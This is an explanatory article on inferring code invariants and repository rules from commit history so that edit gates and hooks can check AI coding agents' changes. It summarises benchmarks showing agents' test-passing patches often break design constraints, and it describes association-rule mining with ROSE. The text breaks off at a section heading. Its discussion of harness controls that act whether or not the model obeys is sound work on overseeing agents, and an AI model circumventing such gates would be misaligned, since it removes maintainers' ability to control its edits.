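# Learning code invariants from repository history to constrain AI coding agents

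## What a learned invariant is and what it would check

An invariant is a property that should hold in every execution or every version of a program. For example, an account balance should never fall below zero, and a program should open a file before reading from it. Software projects rely on many such properties that nobody has written down. Learning invariants from repository history means inferring them from a project's past changes, review comments, and tests. Researchers have pursued parts of this idea since the 1990s, mainly to help human programmers. A newer use is to constrain AI coding agents, which edit code with little supervision and can break an unwritten property while every test passes.

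### The working vocabulary

Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores a project's history as commits. A commit is a snapshot of all the project's files, with an author, a message and a pointer to the commit or commits before it. A diff lists the lines that differ between two snapshots. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that Git computes diffs only on request, though developers often treat a commit as a change. Git also doesn't record file renames. It infers them from how many lines two files have in common, so anyone who traces a rule back through years of commits relies partly on guesses.

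A test suite is a collection of small programs that run a project's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Continuous integration automatically runs that suite, often with other checks, on each proposed change.

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop, where a chat assistant only offers text for a person to paste in. The harness is the software around the model that lets it do these things. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its product Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter definition. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools that act on an environment, manage what enters the model's context, and include at least one control that works whether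 or not the model obeys. A check built from a learned invariant would be a control of this sort. (The older phrase "test harness" means something else: the scripts and stand-in components that run tests.)

### Invariants, likely invariants and repository rules

In the research literature, an invariant usually belongs to a particular place in the code, called a program point, most often a function's entry or exit. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) give simple examples in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*: a variable is constant, is never zero, or stays within a range. A programmer could use explicit invariants to see what to preserve when changing code, but in practice invariants are usually implicit, as Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) observed in *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution*.

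A likely invariant is a property that held in everything observed so far. Tools such as Daikon find likely invariants by watching a program run and keeping the properties that no run contradicted. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) defines the possible outcomes for a candidate invariant, which is a true-or-false expression that a tool proposes for a program point. The tool reports the candidate as held if the tests evaluated it at least once and never found it false. One false result or one exception makes it falsified. If no test reached the program point, the candidate counts as never executed, and the tests provide no evidence for or against it.

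Whether a property held therefore depends on the tests as well as the program. If every test of an online shop happens to use euros, then `currency == "EUR"` holds in every run, and a check built on it would reject a legitimate sale in dollars. Such mistakes are common. *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) reports that Daikon, run on a binary-search routine with an initial test suite, produced 62 candidate loop properties, most of which were invalid because the tests were incomplete.

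A repository rule is a wider notion: any requirement that a project expects of changes, whether or not a computer can test it. Researchers use several names for it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, speak of design constraints. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, speak of norms, and their system, RepoNorm, stores each norm in four parts:

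n = (r, s, c, e)

Here r is the required behaviour, s the files it applies to, c the condition that activates it and e any exception. Suppose a project's maintainers ask contributors, in the contribution guide, to use the pytest tool for new tests. The behaviour is "use pytest", the scope is the test directory, the condition is "when adding new tests", and there is no exception. If a tool drops the condition, every old test that doesn't use pytest violates the norm.

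### Four kinds of property

A value property constrains the data at a program point.

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    account.balance -= amount
    assert account.balance >= 0
```

The `assert` statement stops the program if the balance is negative. Value properties can also relate several values and call the project's own functions. Arvan and colleagues give the example of a method in Spring, a Java framework, that converts an object from one type to another. Their tool found that if the object's type is already acceptable, the method returns the object unchanged.

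An ordering property constrains the sequence of events.

```python
ledger = open("ledger.csv")
rows = ledger.read()      # correct: the file is open
ledger.close()
more = ledger.read()      # violation: the file is closed
```

Python detects this mistake by itself, but it has no built-in check that a payment service authorises a card before charging it. A checker for an ordering property has to track earlier events, usually by keeping a small record of the current state ("open", "closed") and updating it at each call.

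A structural property concerns how the code is arranged, whatever happens when it runs.

```python
# interface/profile_page.py
from services.accounts import get_profile    # allowed
from storage.database import run_query       # violation
```

The rule is that the interface layer never calls the database directly. A checker can read the import lines without running the code, but it will miss an interface function that reaches the database through a helper.

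A change property concerns the diff. For example, a new field in a data model may need a migration, a script that alters existing databases to match the code.

```text
models/customer.py              + phone = TextField()
migrations/0042_add_phone.py    (missing from the change)
```

A checker must know that the field is new to apply this rule, so it needs the versions before and after the edit. Jinja, a Python library for text templates, has a change property of this kind, since its contribution guide requires a changelog entry with every code change. He, Zhang and colleagues report a case in which an agent extended a Jinja function, added tests and updated the function's documentation. The patch passed all 171 functional checks for the task but had no changelog entry.

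### What code can test and what needs judgement

Each of the four examples above could run as a check. Checking value and ordering properties generally requires running the program, while a tool can check many structural and change properties by reading files. Many repository rules don't fit any of these types. For example, a reviewer may ask a contributor to reuse existing functionality where it makes sense, and only a human or model reading the patch can tell whether it does.

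Researchers disagree about how much of a project's unwritten knowledge falls on each side. Yu and colleagues argue that design constraints are non-executable and depend on context, because different code can carry out the same design decision. Their example is a simplified account of an issue in Django, a web framework. An early patch handled duplicate database results by calling `distinct()`, and it passed every test. Developers later reverted it because it mishandled duplicates on PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django applications use. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose another. Yu and colleagues use a language model to judge patches against constraints like these. The Django case only partly supports their view, because a test on PostgreSQL would probably have exposed the fault, although the comparison of the three solutions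 is harder to reduce to a test.

Other researchers have turned some review comments into tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Pydantic, a Python library that validates data. A contributor first altered a public interface so that users could leave certain extra fields out of the output. A reviewer objected that this would break existing users' code and suggested adding a parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are left out of the output, and a separate test can check that code written for the old interface still works.

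SWE-Gate contains 303 repair tasks built on this pattern. Each comes with one patch that passes the functional test but fails the constraint test, and another that passes both, so the constraint is neither redundant nor impossible to satisfy. The benchmark shows that executable review constraints exist, but it doesn't measure what share of all review comments they make up, because He, Wang and colleagues first filtered out requests about naming, formatting and documentation, along with any that were too vague to verify.

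Working out what a rule covers, before checking it, can also take judgement. In Jinja, several filters (functions that transform a value inside a template) return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. From these, RepoNorm first guessed that every filter reducing a sequence to a single value does so. The filters `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` fit, but `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string. The corrected rule covers only filters that select an element from their input. A language model had to read the functions to work this out, because a search for the word "undefined" does not show what a function does with empty input. Checking a filter such as `first` then only requires passing it an empty list and looking at the result.

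### Two senses of "runtime check"

The phrase "runtime check" is ambiguous when an agent is at work, because two things are running, the program and the agent.

A program check, such as the `assert` in the withdrawal function, runs inside the program, in tests or in production. It can fire only when the code around it runs. Arvan and colleagues insert similar code, which they call probes, at the entry and exit of each method and then run the project's existing tests.

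An edit gate is a point where the harness or the version-control system tests an agent's change and can refuse it. Git has long offered hooks, which are optional scripts that run during a command. According to Git's glossary, a hook can check a command in advance and abort it. Claude Code also has hooks. According to Anthropic's guide, a script can run before each file edit, and if it ends with exit code 2, the harness blocks the edit and passes the script's explanation to the model, which can then try something else. When a fixed rule can't settle the decision, the hook can use a language model to decide instead.

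Some working projects already use edit gates to enforce properties of code changes. *Aether.jl* (2026) describes a fluid-dynamics simulation code whose developers use a hook that rejects any commit that changes code without adding an entry to the session journal. A warning that the agent can ignore is not a gate. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one repository, describes both. After an edit, a script reminds the agent which documents usually need a matching update, and every commit must pass 17 automatic checks before Git accepts it.

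An edit gate can use program checks by running the test suite on the edited code with the checks switched on, and rejecting the edit if a check fails. A check that first fails in production can still stop a bad transaction, but the faulty edit is already in the code.

### From history to a decision about an edit

Getting from a project's past to a verdict on an agent's edit takes six steps.

1. Collect evidence from commits, review comments, source code and test runs.
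2. Propose candidate invariants or rules that would explain the evidence.
3. Discard the false ones, for instance by running tests or searching for counterexamples.
4. Build a checker for each survivor, in a form that suits its kind.
5. Run the checkers on an agent's edit.
6. Decide what a violation means. The agent may have broken something, the learned invariant may have been wrong from the start, or the task may have called for a change in the old behaviour.

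Researchers have studied these steps separately, but as of October 2026 no published system appears to combine them all. Arvan and colleagues' tool proposes candidates and discards false ones, but it relies on source code and test runs, and it does not judge edits. *Invalidator* (2023) uses likely invariants to assess whether a patch is correct, but it also infers them from executions rather than from a project's history. RepoNorm consults that history when a question about a candidate requires it, then gives the agent a package of written norms, which the agent may consult or overlook. *Learning to Commit* (2026) similarly turns past commits into a memory that guides what an agent writes. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) learn guardrails from 642 recorded failures of coding agents, so their evidence concerns how agents behave and may not include the properties that a particular codebase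 maintains.

Two single-project accounts go further along the chain, with a person's help. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, past failures become new rules or code checks once the author approves them. In the other account, the agent working on the simulation code reviews its human partner's corrections and considers which generalise. The agent had placed configuration checks inside the simulation's repeated cycle in three consecutive sessions, and the third correction became a rule that such checks belong only where the program first sets up the simulation. Neither account shows that the method would work in another repository, or without someone to approve each rule.

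In a hypothetical payments service, total refunds on a purchase must never exceed the original charge. An old bug fix enforced this by adding a guard to the refund function and a test that calls that function. Years later, an agent adds a way to refund many orders at once. The new code writes refunds straight to the database, so it bypasses the guard, and the old test doesn't cover it. The whole test suite passes, but a customer can now get back more than they paid.

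## What coding agents preserve and break, with and without written rules

The refund example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how often real agents write patches that pass the tests and still break a project's rules. Many of these studies start from SWE-bench, a benchmark of issues (bug reports and feature requests) that open-source projects have already resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and its patch succeeds if it passes hidden tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people screened to remove issues whose tests were likely to reject valid fixes. SWE-bench Pro requires much larger changes.

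### Passing tests and satisfying design constraints

Yu and colleagues built the SWE-Shield benchmark on top of both. It links 495 issues from six projects to 1,787 design constraints. Language models extracted the constraints from past code reviews, and human annotators then checked them. Each constraint describes a design problem, one or more ways to solve it, and when each solution is suitable.

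Three language models judge every patch against every constraint for its issue, and they vote. A constraint is satisfied if the patch adopts the prescribed solution, violated if the patch contradicts it, and neutral if it has no bearing on what the patch changed. A verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" needs two votes, and without them the verdict is neutral. Each issue then counts towards one of three rates:

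- The design satisfaction rate is the share of issues where at least one constraint applied and the patch satisfied all that did.
- The design violation rate is the share where the patch violated at least one constraint.
- The design neutral rate is the share where no constraint applied.

A patch that satisfies three constraints and violates a fourth therefore counts as a violation.

On the Verified part of SWE-Shield, the agents passed the tests on 70.25% to 75.95% of issues (a table in the paper gives 76.95% for the best agent). Across the whole benchmark, their design satisfaction rates ranged from 32.64% to 50.20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the SWE-agent harness achieved the 50.20% rate on the Pro part, where it passed the tests on only 42.69% of issues.

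Few patches both passed the tests and satisfied the constraints. Gemini 3 Pro, in a harness called Live-SWE-agent, passed the tests on 76.95% of issues, but it passed and also satisfied every applicable constraint on only 34.57%. The paper's table labels the other 42.39% as passing with a violation, which overstates the violations because that figure includes patches to which no constraint applied.

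Yu and colleagues also tested whether patches that passed the tests were more likely to satisfy their constraints. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The highest value for any agent was 0.1157, and none of the seven associations was statistically significant. Knowing that a patch passed therefore gives a developer almost no information about whether it respects the project's design. This is partly because Yu and colleagues excluded descriptions of plain functional bugs from the constraints, and tests catch those bugs best. Mistakes by the judging models would also hide some of any real association.

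The Django issue about duplicate database results is one of the SWE-bench tasks. Django's reviewers finally chose to solve it with `Exists()`, which checks only whether a matching row exists in the database. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, its patch called `distinct()`, the fix that Django had already tried and withdrawn. The patch passed every test, none of which reflected the evidence against `distinct()` in the project's history.

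Another Django case concerns `lock()`, a function that tries to lock a file and returns whether it succeeded. In simplified form, the version that the reviewers wanted looks like this:

```python
def lock(file, flags):
    try:
        fcntl.flock(file, flags)
        return True
    except BlockingIOError:      # another process holds the lock
        return False
```

An agent's patch caught `OSError` instead. That broader class also covers faults such as an invalid file handle, so the function would report those faults as an ordinary busy lock. A test could check this constraint by making `flock` raise a different error and confirming that `lock()` passes it on to the caller.

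The satisfaction rates depend on three judging models, which may misjudge whether a constraint applies to a patch or reject a patch that meets the constraint in an unfamiliar way. Voting doesn't help when the models make the same mistake. At least two of the three agreed in 95.25% of cases, but human experts who assessed the verdicts on 318 patches agreed with only 80.8%. With about one verdict in five in dispute, the true rates could differ from the published ones by several percentage points.

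An extracted constraint may be wrong or out of date. Yu and colleagues found that some patches that developers had accepted didn't fully satisfy the relevant constraints. Their main results table has no row for human patches, so readers can't tell from it how close to 100% a good human contributor would come.

In a further experiment, agents received the constraints for each issue and were asked to revise their first patches. This is close to an ideal case for written advice, since the judges apply exactly the same rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell the most, from 37.15% to 30.80%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 39.92% to 35.27%. Every model still violated a constraint on more than 30% of issues.

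One agent recognised from its guidance that it should reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions, but it didn't make them the first choice in the code, and in some cases the patch still used the agent's own version. After revision, every model except GPT-5 passed the tests less often. Yu and colleagues compared the revised patches with the same agents' first attempts, so some of the change, in either direction, may come from having a second attempt and not from the constraints.

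### What human reviewers reject

Human reviewers can test whether the judging models exaggerate the problem. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from the SWE-bench projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) written by agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one.

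METR also adjusted for disagreement among reviewers. The maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time therefore has an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. Success rates based on the tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates.

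Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, broke other code, or was of poor quality, which includes ignoring the project's standards. These categories don't show how many rejections a learned invariant could have prevented. Patches that break other code may violate an invariant, and so may some of those rejected for quality, though others may just be long-winded.

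METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally ask for, and this favoured the agents. But each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and later models may do better.

*SecProbe* (2026), a study of security repairs, reports a much lower figure. Experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, but they appear to have examined only 41 patches in all, so the true share may be higher. The study's tests also run exploits against the repaired code. The experts asked only whether a patch met its security requirement, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would accept the whole change.

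Reviewers also miss faults. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. In 17 of 28 cases, the fix's own tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. A maintainer's approval is better evidence than a passing test suite, but it doesn't guarantee that a change preserved everything it should have.

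### What agents copy from nearby code

Agents can also learn a project's habits by reading its code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials to find out what code an agent imitates and whether written instructions can override that imitation. Most trials used a small task manager written for the experiment in Flask, a Python web framework. The program had six endpoints, the addresses at which a web service accepts requests. Three handled tasks and three handled projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add another endpoint for tasks.

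There were six choices to make, such as how to name fields and how to report errors. One concerned the form of an identifier:

```python
return {"id": task.id}         # a number
return {"id": str(task.id)}    # a string
```

The hidden tests accepted either form and the functional requirements stayed the same, so any change in the agents' choices came from the guidance available to them.

In the first of the experiment's three stages, Zhu and colleagues deleted all six endpoints to see what agents do with no example to follow. The four agents, which ran two Claude models and two GPT models, made the same choices almost every time. For instance, they returned identifiers as numbers, and they picked their usual default in 359 of 360 runs.

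In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues restored the endpoints and varied which option each one used. When all six used the opposite of an agent's default, the agents followed the existing code, again in 359 of 360 runs. The task description in this stage included an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions, as many contribution guides do, so the result doesn't show what agents would do without that instruction.

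The location of the examples mattered far more than their number. When the three task files, which deal with the same resource as the new endpoint, used one option and the three project files used the other, the agents followed the task files in 347 of 360 runs (96%). When only the project files used the alternative, agents adopted it in 13 of 360 runs (4%). Zhu and colleagues call the task files "local" and the project files "sibling" files. The agents had not overlooked the project files. In all 45 trials where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose between the two identifier formats in this way, the project files were in its context, and in 22 of them its transcript discussed the conflict.

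Imitation became less predictable with fewer local examples. Adoption was 21% when one of three local files contained the example and 49% when two did. The outcome could also depend on which files held the examples. In one setting, GPT-6 Sol used string identifiers in none of 15 runs when two files contained them, but in all 15 when Zhu and colleagues moved the same two examples to a different pair of files.

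They repeated the local and sibling comparison in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working solutions that they could classify followed the local way of handling errors. 355 of 417 working solutions (85%) matched the local code on whether to wrap a response in an outer `data` field.

Agents are thus fairly likely to follow a habit that is visible in the surrounding files, but less likely to follow a rule that applies across the whole project, because they may see it followed in one part of the code and not apply it in another. In the refund example, the guard was in the function for single refunds, and the agent wrote its new code somewhere else. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only matters of form, where either choice was acceptable and neither caused a failure, so their results don't directly measure how often agents carry over a safety condition.

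### A written rule against existing code

In the third stage, all six endpoints used one option, and Zhu and colleagues asked for the other. They compared four kinds of guidance, over 60 runs each, and counted a run as a success if the code passed the tests and used the requested option.

| Guidance in the task description | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| Code example only | 38 of 60 |
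| Written rule only | 59 of 60 |
| Written rule and code example | 60 of 60 |

The written rule named the option to use and stated that it took priority over the existing code, while the code example showed the option without explanation. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 never followed it for string identifiers. An agent given an unexplained example could still follow other examples in the repository, whereas the rule specifies which to follow.

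The rule worked equally well in the instruction file that the harness loads automatically, with 60 successes in 60 runs. In the four open-source projects, adding such a file raised successes from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120. The evidence is otherwise narrow, since the third stage covered only two of the six choices and the open-source version covered one.

### Instruction files and task success

These instruction files are usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. By the AGENTS.md project's own count, more than 60,000 public repositories contain one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such files help agents complete real tasks. The researchers assembled 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already written an instruction file. They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The projects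 in SWE-bench Lite have no instruction files, so the researchers had agents generate them.

Four agents attempted the tasks with and without instruction files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while files generated by agents lowered it by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones. All of these differences are small enough to be chance (p = 0.21 for the developers' files). The generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

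The agents generally followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which accounts for the higher cost. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study that found efficiency gains from AGENTS.md files but didn't control for how the files reached the agent.

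Gloaguen and colleagues measured success by whether the tests passed. If passing tests reveals as little about design constraints as SWE-Shield suggests, an instruction file could make an agent follow every project convention without changing the success rate. The study is therefore a reason not to expect better test results from such files, but it doesn't show that written rules fail to protect a project's conventions. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to requirements that the project doesn't already document. They also removed the commit history from the 138 new tasks, so the agents couldn't look there for the reasons behind the code.

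### The effect of a package of learned rules

RepoNorm, which prepares its norms before anyone chooses a task, comes closer to testing whether learned rules change what agents do. He et al. measured the effect on RepoNormBench, a set of 121 coding tasks from six fairly small Python projects. They compiled 160 reference norms for these projects without looking at RepoNorm's output, and wrote automated checks for them.

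Their main measure is the norm compliance rate (NCR):

NCR = (1 / |T|) × Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

Here T is the set of tasks with at least one norm that the checks could mark as passed or failed, Pᵢ is the number of norms that the patch for task i passed, and Fᵢ is the number it failed. The sum runs over T. Every task has equal weight, however many norms apply to it, so if one patch passes three of four norms and another passes one of two, the NCR is the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

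He and colleagues split the norms into two groups. Contribution norms cover the work that accompanies a change, such as tests, documentation, changelog entries, style and type annotations. Behavioural norms cover what the program does and what it exposes to other code. Three models attempted each task under three conditions: with no extra guidance, with documentation generated by the CodeWiki tool, and with RepoNorm's package.

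| Model | Measure | No guidance | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Contribution NCR | 33.82% | 34.75% | 49.19% |
| | Behavioural NCR | 96.46% | 95.45% | 96.03% |
| | All functional tests passed | 59.50% | 66.94% | 68.60% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Contribution NCR | 32.15% | 29.31% | 43.39% |
| | Behavioural NCR | 94.75% | 93.03% | 93.77% |
| | All functional tests passed | 44.63% | 44.63% | 52.07% |
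| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Contribution NCR | 25.28% | 25.63% | 33.28% |
| | Behavioural NCR | 87.60% | 87.84% | 90.28% |
| | All functional tests passed | 30.58% | 37.19% | 36.36% |

RepoNorm raised compliance with contribution norms by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with no guidance, and the confidence intervals for all three models exclude zero. Compliance also rose for norms that the task description didn't mention, for example from 52.07% to 61.28% with DeepSeek. General documentation didn't produce a comparable gain. CodeWiki may explain how a project works, but the agent still has to work out which statements are obligations.

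RepoNorm produced no clear gain on behavioural norms. Two models did slightly worse with it and one did better. Agents already met about 88% to 96% of these norms without help, so there was little room to improve. This is the less encouraging half of the result for a project that wants to protect its invariants, since most invariants concern behaviour.

More solutions passed the functional tests with RepoNorm than without guidance, by 5.79 to 9.09 percentage points, but the differences were not statistically significant. DeepSeek's difference came closest, with a p-value of 0.052, which rose to 0.575 after correction for the 12 comparisons that He and colleagues made. Few patches passed all the functional tests and complied with every applicable norm. With RepoNorm, the three models produced ten, six and two such patches out of 121, compared with four, three and one without it.

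The extra guidance also increased token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes) by about a third and running time by about a quarter. All three models are fast and low-cost, and each attempted a task only once per condition, so the size of the effect could differ for stronger agents.

One failure without guidance shows what a high behavioural score can conceal. Tiktoken is a library that splits text into tokens. Its core, written in the language Rust, rejects text that contains a surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a character such as an emoji. The existing Python function therefore repairs the text and tries again:

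```python
try:
    return rust_encode(text)
except UnicodeEncodeError:
    repaired = text.encode("utf-16", "surrogatepass").decode("utf-16", "replace")
    return rust_encode(repaired)
```

DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add an option that splits long text into overlapping chunks and encodes each one. The task required it to keep the repair step for unchunked text, and it did. Its new code for chunks skipped the repair step and called the Rust core directly. All 18 functional checks passed, but text that the library could previously handle would now cause an error with chunking turned on.

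The unwritten rule was that any code passing text to the Rust core must be able to recover from surrogates. The existing function followed this rule and a comment explained why, so the agent had an example nearby. The agent kept the behaviour named in the task but didn't extend it to the new path. A short test can check this rule by switching chunking on, encoding a string that contains a surrogate, and confirming that no error occurs.

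### Why advice leaves violations behind

Written advice worked almost perfectly in Zhu and colleagues' study and much less well in the other studies, and much of the difference comes from the rules themselves. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent one rule, which specified the exact form of a line it was certain to write. RepoNorm's packages averaged about 142 norms each, and the agent decided which ones to read. SWE-Shield's constraints often require an agent to work out which of several designs suits the situation.

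The advice can also be incomplete. RepoNorm's default package fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms, so even an agent that followed every entry would have had no guidance on many of the others. Even when the package includes a rule, the agent may never open the right page or may apply the rule only partly, as with the minimum and maximum functions.

None of these studies tested an edit gate, which doesn't depend on the agent finding or remembering a rule. He and colleagues had most of what a gate needs, because RepoNormBench can check its norms automatically, but they ran the checks only to score finished patches and didn't show the agents the results. They also tested the checks on patches they wrote for that purpose. The checks rejected no compliant patches and caught 302 of 341 deliberate violations. The 39 they missed were all changes to documentation that was present but misleading.

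With a gate, the agent working on Tiktoken would have learned that chunked text with a surrogate raised an error, and could have fixed it before submitting the patch. Agents would plausibly repair most failures this specific, but this hasn't been shown. In SWE-Shield, most models passed fewer tests after revising their patches to satisfy the constraints, so a gate would need to rerun the functional tests after every repair.

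A mistaken learned rule can do harm whether a gate enforces it or an instruction file offers it as advice. A gate will block good work that breaks the rule, while agents given the rule as advice will probably spread the mistake through new code. The agents that Zhu and colleagues tested followed a written rule in 59 of 60 runs even though every existing endpoint contradicted it. If the tests accept either form, as they did in that experiment, they won't catch the mistake.

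## Mining rules from the record of commits

A project's commits hold information that its current files lack. In the refund example, the files contain the guard, but only the commit that added it shows that a developer treated its absence as a bug. Diffs also show which files developers edit together, even when no import or function call connects them. A revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one, is evidence that the earlier change was a mistake. After Django reverted its `distinct()` fix, only the history recorded that the fix had failed.

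Researchers learn rules from the record of commits mainly by counting which edits keep appearing together or by examining a single bug fix in detail.

### Association rules

Counting usually relies on association-rule mining, which retailers use to find products that customers buy together. Applied to a repository, it treats each commit as a basket and the files it changes as the purchases. A rule A ⇒ B means that commits that change file A also tend to change file B.

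```text
support count (A ⇒ B) = number of commits that touch both A and B
support (A ⇒ B)       = support count / number of all commits
confidence (A ⇒ B)    = support count / number of commits that touch A
lift (A ⇒ B)          = confidence (A ⇒ B) / share of all commits that touch B
```

Suppose a project has 1,000 commits, of which 40 touch file A, 50 touch file B and 34 touch both. The rule A ⇒ B has a support count of 34 and a support of 3.4%. Its confidence is 34/40 = 0.85, so 85% of the commits that touch A also touch B. The reverse rule, B ⇒ A, has a confidence of 34/50 = 0.68.

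File B appears in 5% of all commits, so the lift is 0.85/0.05 = 17. If the two files were unrelated, about 2 of A's 40 commits would also touch B, but 34 did, which is 17 times as many. The other six commits touched A without B, and the counts alone don't show whether these were mistakes or legitimate exceptions.

Lift helps filter out files that change all the time. A changelog that appears in 850 of the 1,000 commits would probably also appear in about 34 of the 40 commits that touch A. The confidence would again be 0.85, but the lift would be 1, because touching A makes a changelog edit no more likely than usual. However, a miner that keeps only high-lift rules would discard Jinja's changelog requirement, because it applies to every code change.

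Lift is also unreliable when the counts are small. If two files each appear in only one commit, and it is the same commit, the confidence is 1 and the lift is 1,000. Miners therefore set a minimum support count as well as a minimum confidence. The standard algorithm, Apriori, applies them in order:

1. Count each item and drop those below the minimum support.
2. Combine the survivors into pairs, count the pairs and drop the rare ones, then continue with larger sets. A set can only be frequent if all its subsets are, which saves most of the counting.
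3. Split each frequent set into a left and a right side in every possible way, and keep the rules that reach the minimum confidence.

With a minimum support count of 10 and a minimum confidence of 0.8, the example yields A ⇒ B but not B ⇒ A. A checker for that rule would report any diff that changes A but not B.

### Warnings about missing edits

*Mining Version Histories to Guide Software Changes*, a 2005 paper by Zimmermann, Weißgerber and colleagues, presented ROSE, a tool of this kind that suggests further edits to a programmer and warns about missing ones. ROSE can count changes to individual functions and variables as well as whole files, which often gives more precise rules. In one part of Eclipse, a large programming environment, developers had changed the file `ComparePreferencePage.java` in 40 commits. They had also changed the file `plugin.properties` in 20 of those, so the rule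 linking the two files has a confidence of 0.5. The list `fKeys[]` in the first file holds user preferences. Developers had changed it in 11 commits, and in 10 of those they had also changed `plugin.properties` and the function that sets default values, so the rule for the list has a confidence of 10/11, or 0.91.

A newly written function has no history to learn from. ROSE partly solves this by also recording that a commit added something to a particular file. It can then learn that people who add a constant to `ComparePreferencePage.java` usually edit `plugin.properties` too, whatever the constant's name. This raised the share of related edits that ROSE found from 19% to 25% in commits that added or deleted code.

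Zimmermann and colleagues tested ROSE on eight open-source projects, including Eclipse, the GCC compiler and the PostgreSQL database. For each commit in a test period, they mined rules only from earlier commits. They then gave ROSE part or all of the commit and compared its suggestions with the developer's changes.

| What ROSE received | Cases with a suggestion | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
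| One edit from the commit | 66% | 29% | 33% |
| All edits but one | 3% | 66% | 75% |
| The complete commit | 2% | – | – |

Precision is the share of suggested edits that were in the commit, and recall is the share of the withheld edits that ROSE suggested. Both are averages over the cases where it suggested anything. The first row uses loose thresholds, since a programmer can ignore a poor suggestion. The other two rows use a minimum support count of 3 and a minimum confidence of 0.9, which suit a tool that interrupts people.

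A warning from ROSE is weak evidence that a commit is missing an edit, because ROSE warned about only 3% of incomplete commits and 2% of complete ones. Zimmermann and colleagues nonetheless conclude that developers should take the warnings seriously, because so few complete commits triggered one. If 100 of 1,000 commits left out an edit, ROSE would warn about roughly 3 of those and about 18 of the 900 complete ones, so an edit gate that blocked every warning would be wrong roughly six times in seven. This calculation is rough because large commits count for more in the second row than in the third.

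A larger share of warnings falls on incomplete commits when omissions are common. If half of the commits were incomplete, there would be about 15 warnings on incomplete commits and 10 on complete ones. Coding agents may be closer to this case, since those in He and colleagues' experiment often neglected accompanying work such as changelog entries. ROSE would still miss almost all of the omissions.

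Some of the errors come from the commit record itself. A commit that renames a common function might touch 200 files, creating 19,900 pairs of files that "changed together" without any lasting connection. CVS, the version-control system these projects used, caused a similar problem by recording a merge as one huge change. ROSE therefore ignores any change to more than 30 items. Modern projects often squash a branch, combining its commits into one before merging. A miner must then either keep a large squashed commit and link unrelated edits, or drop it and lose all the evidence inside. Squashing also removes the record of small corrections that developers made while working on the branch.

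Renames cause a second problem, because ROSE doesn't connect a function's new name with its old history. Rules can also become outdated. Zimmermann and colleagues give this as the reason ROSE's predictions for GCC became worse after version 3.0. Giving recent commits more weight raised recall for Eclipse from 0.24 to 0.28 in cases with many suggestions, but made almost no difference for GCC.

Even a rule with perfect confidence may reflect a habit rather than a requirement. In GCC, a data type lists the costs of processor operations, and separate tables hold the values for each processor. An operation added to the type needs a cost in every table, so the rule that the type and the tables change together expresses a real requirement. In PostgreSQL, every commit that changed the manual pages for creating and deleting users also changed the pages for creating and deleting databases. This rule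 has a support count of 11 and a confidence of 1.0, but the pages changed together because they contained duplicated examples and described the same options. An agent that moved the shared text to a single page would improve the manual but break the rule.

### Method calls that belong together

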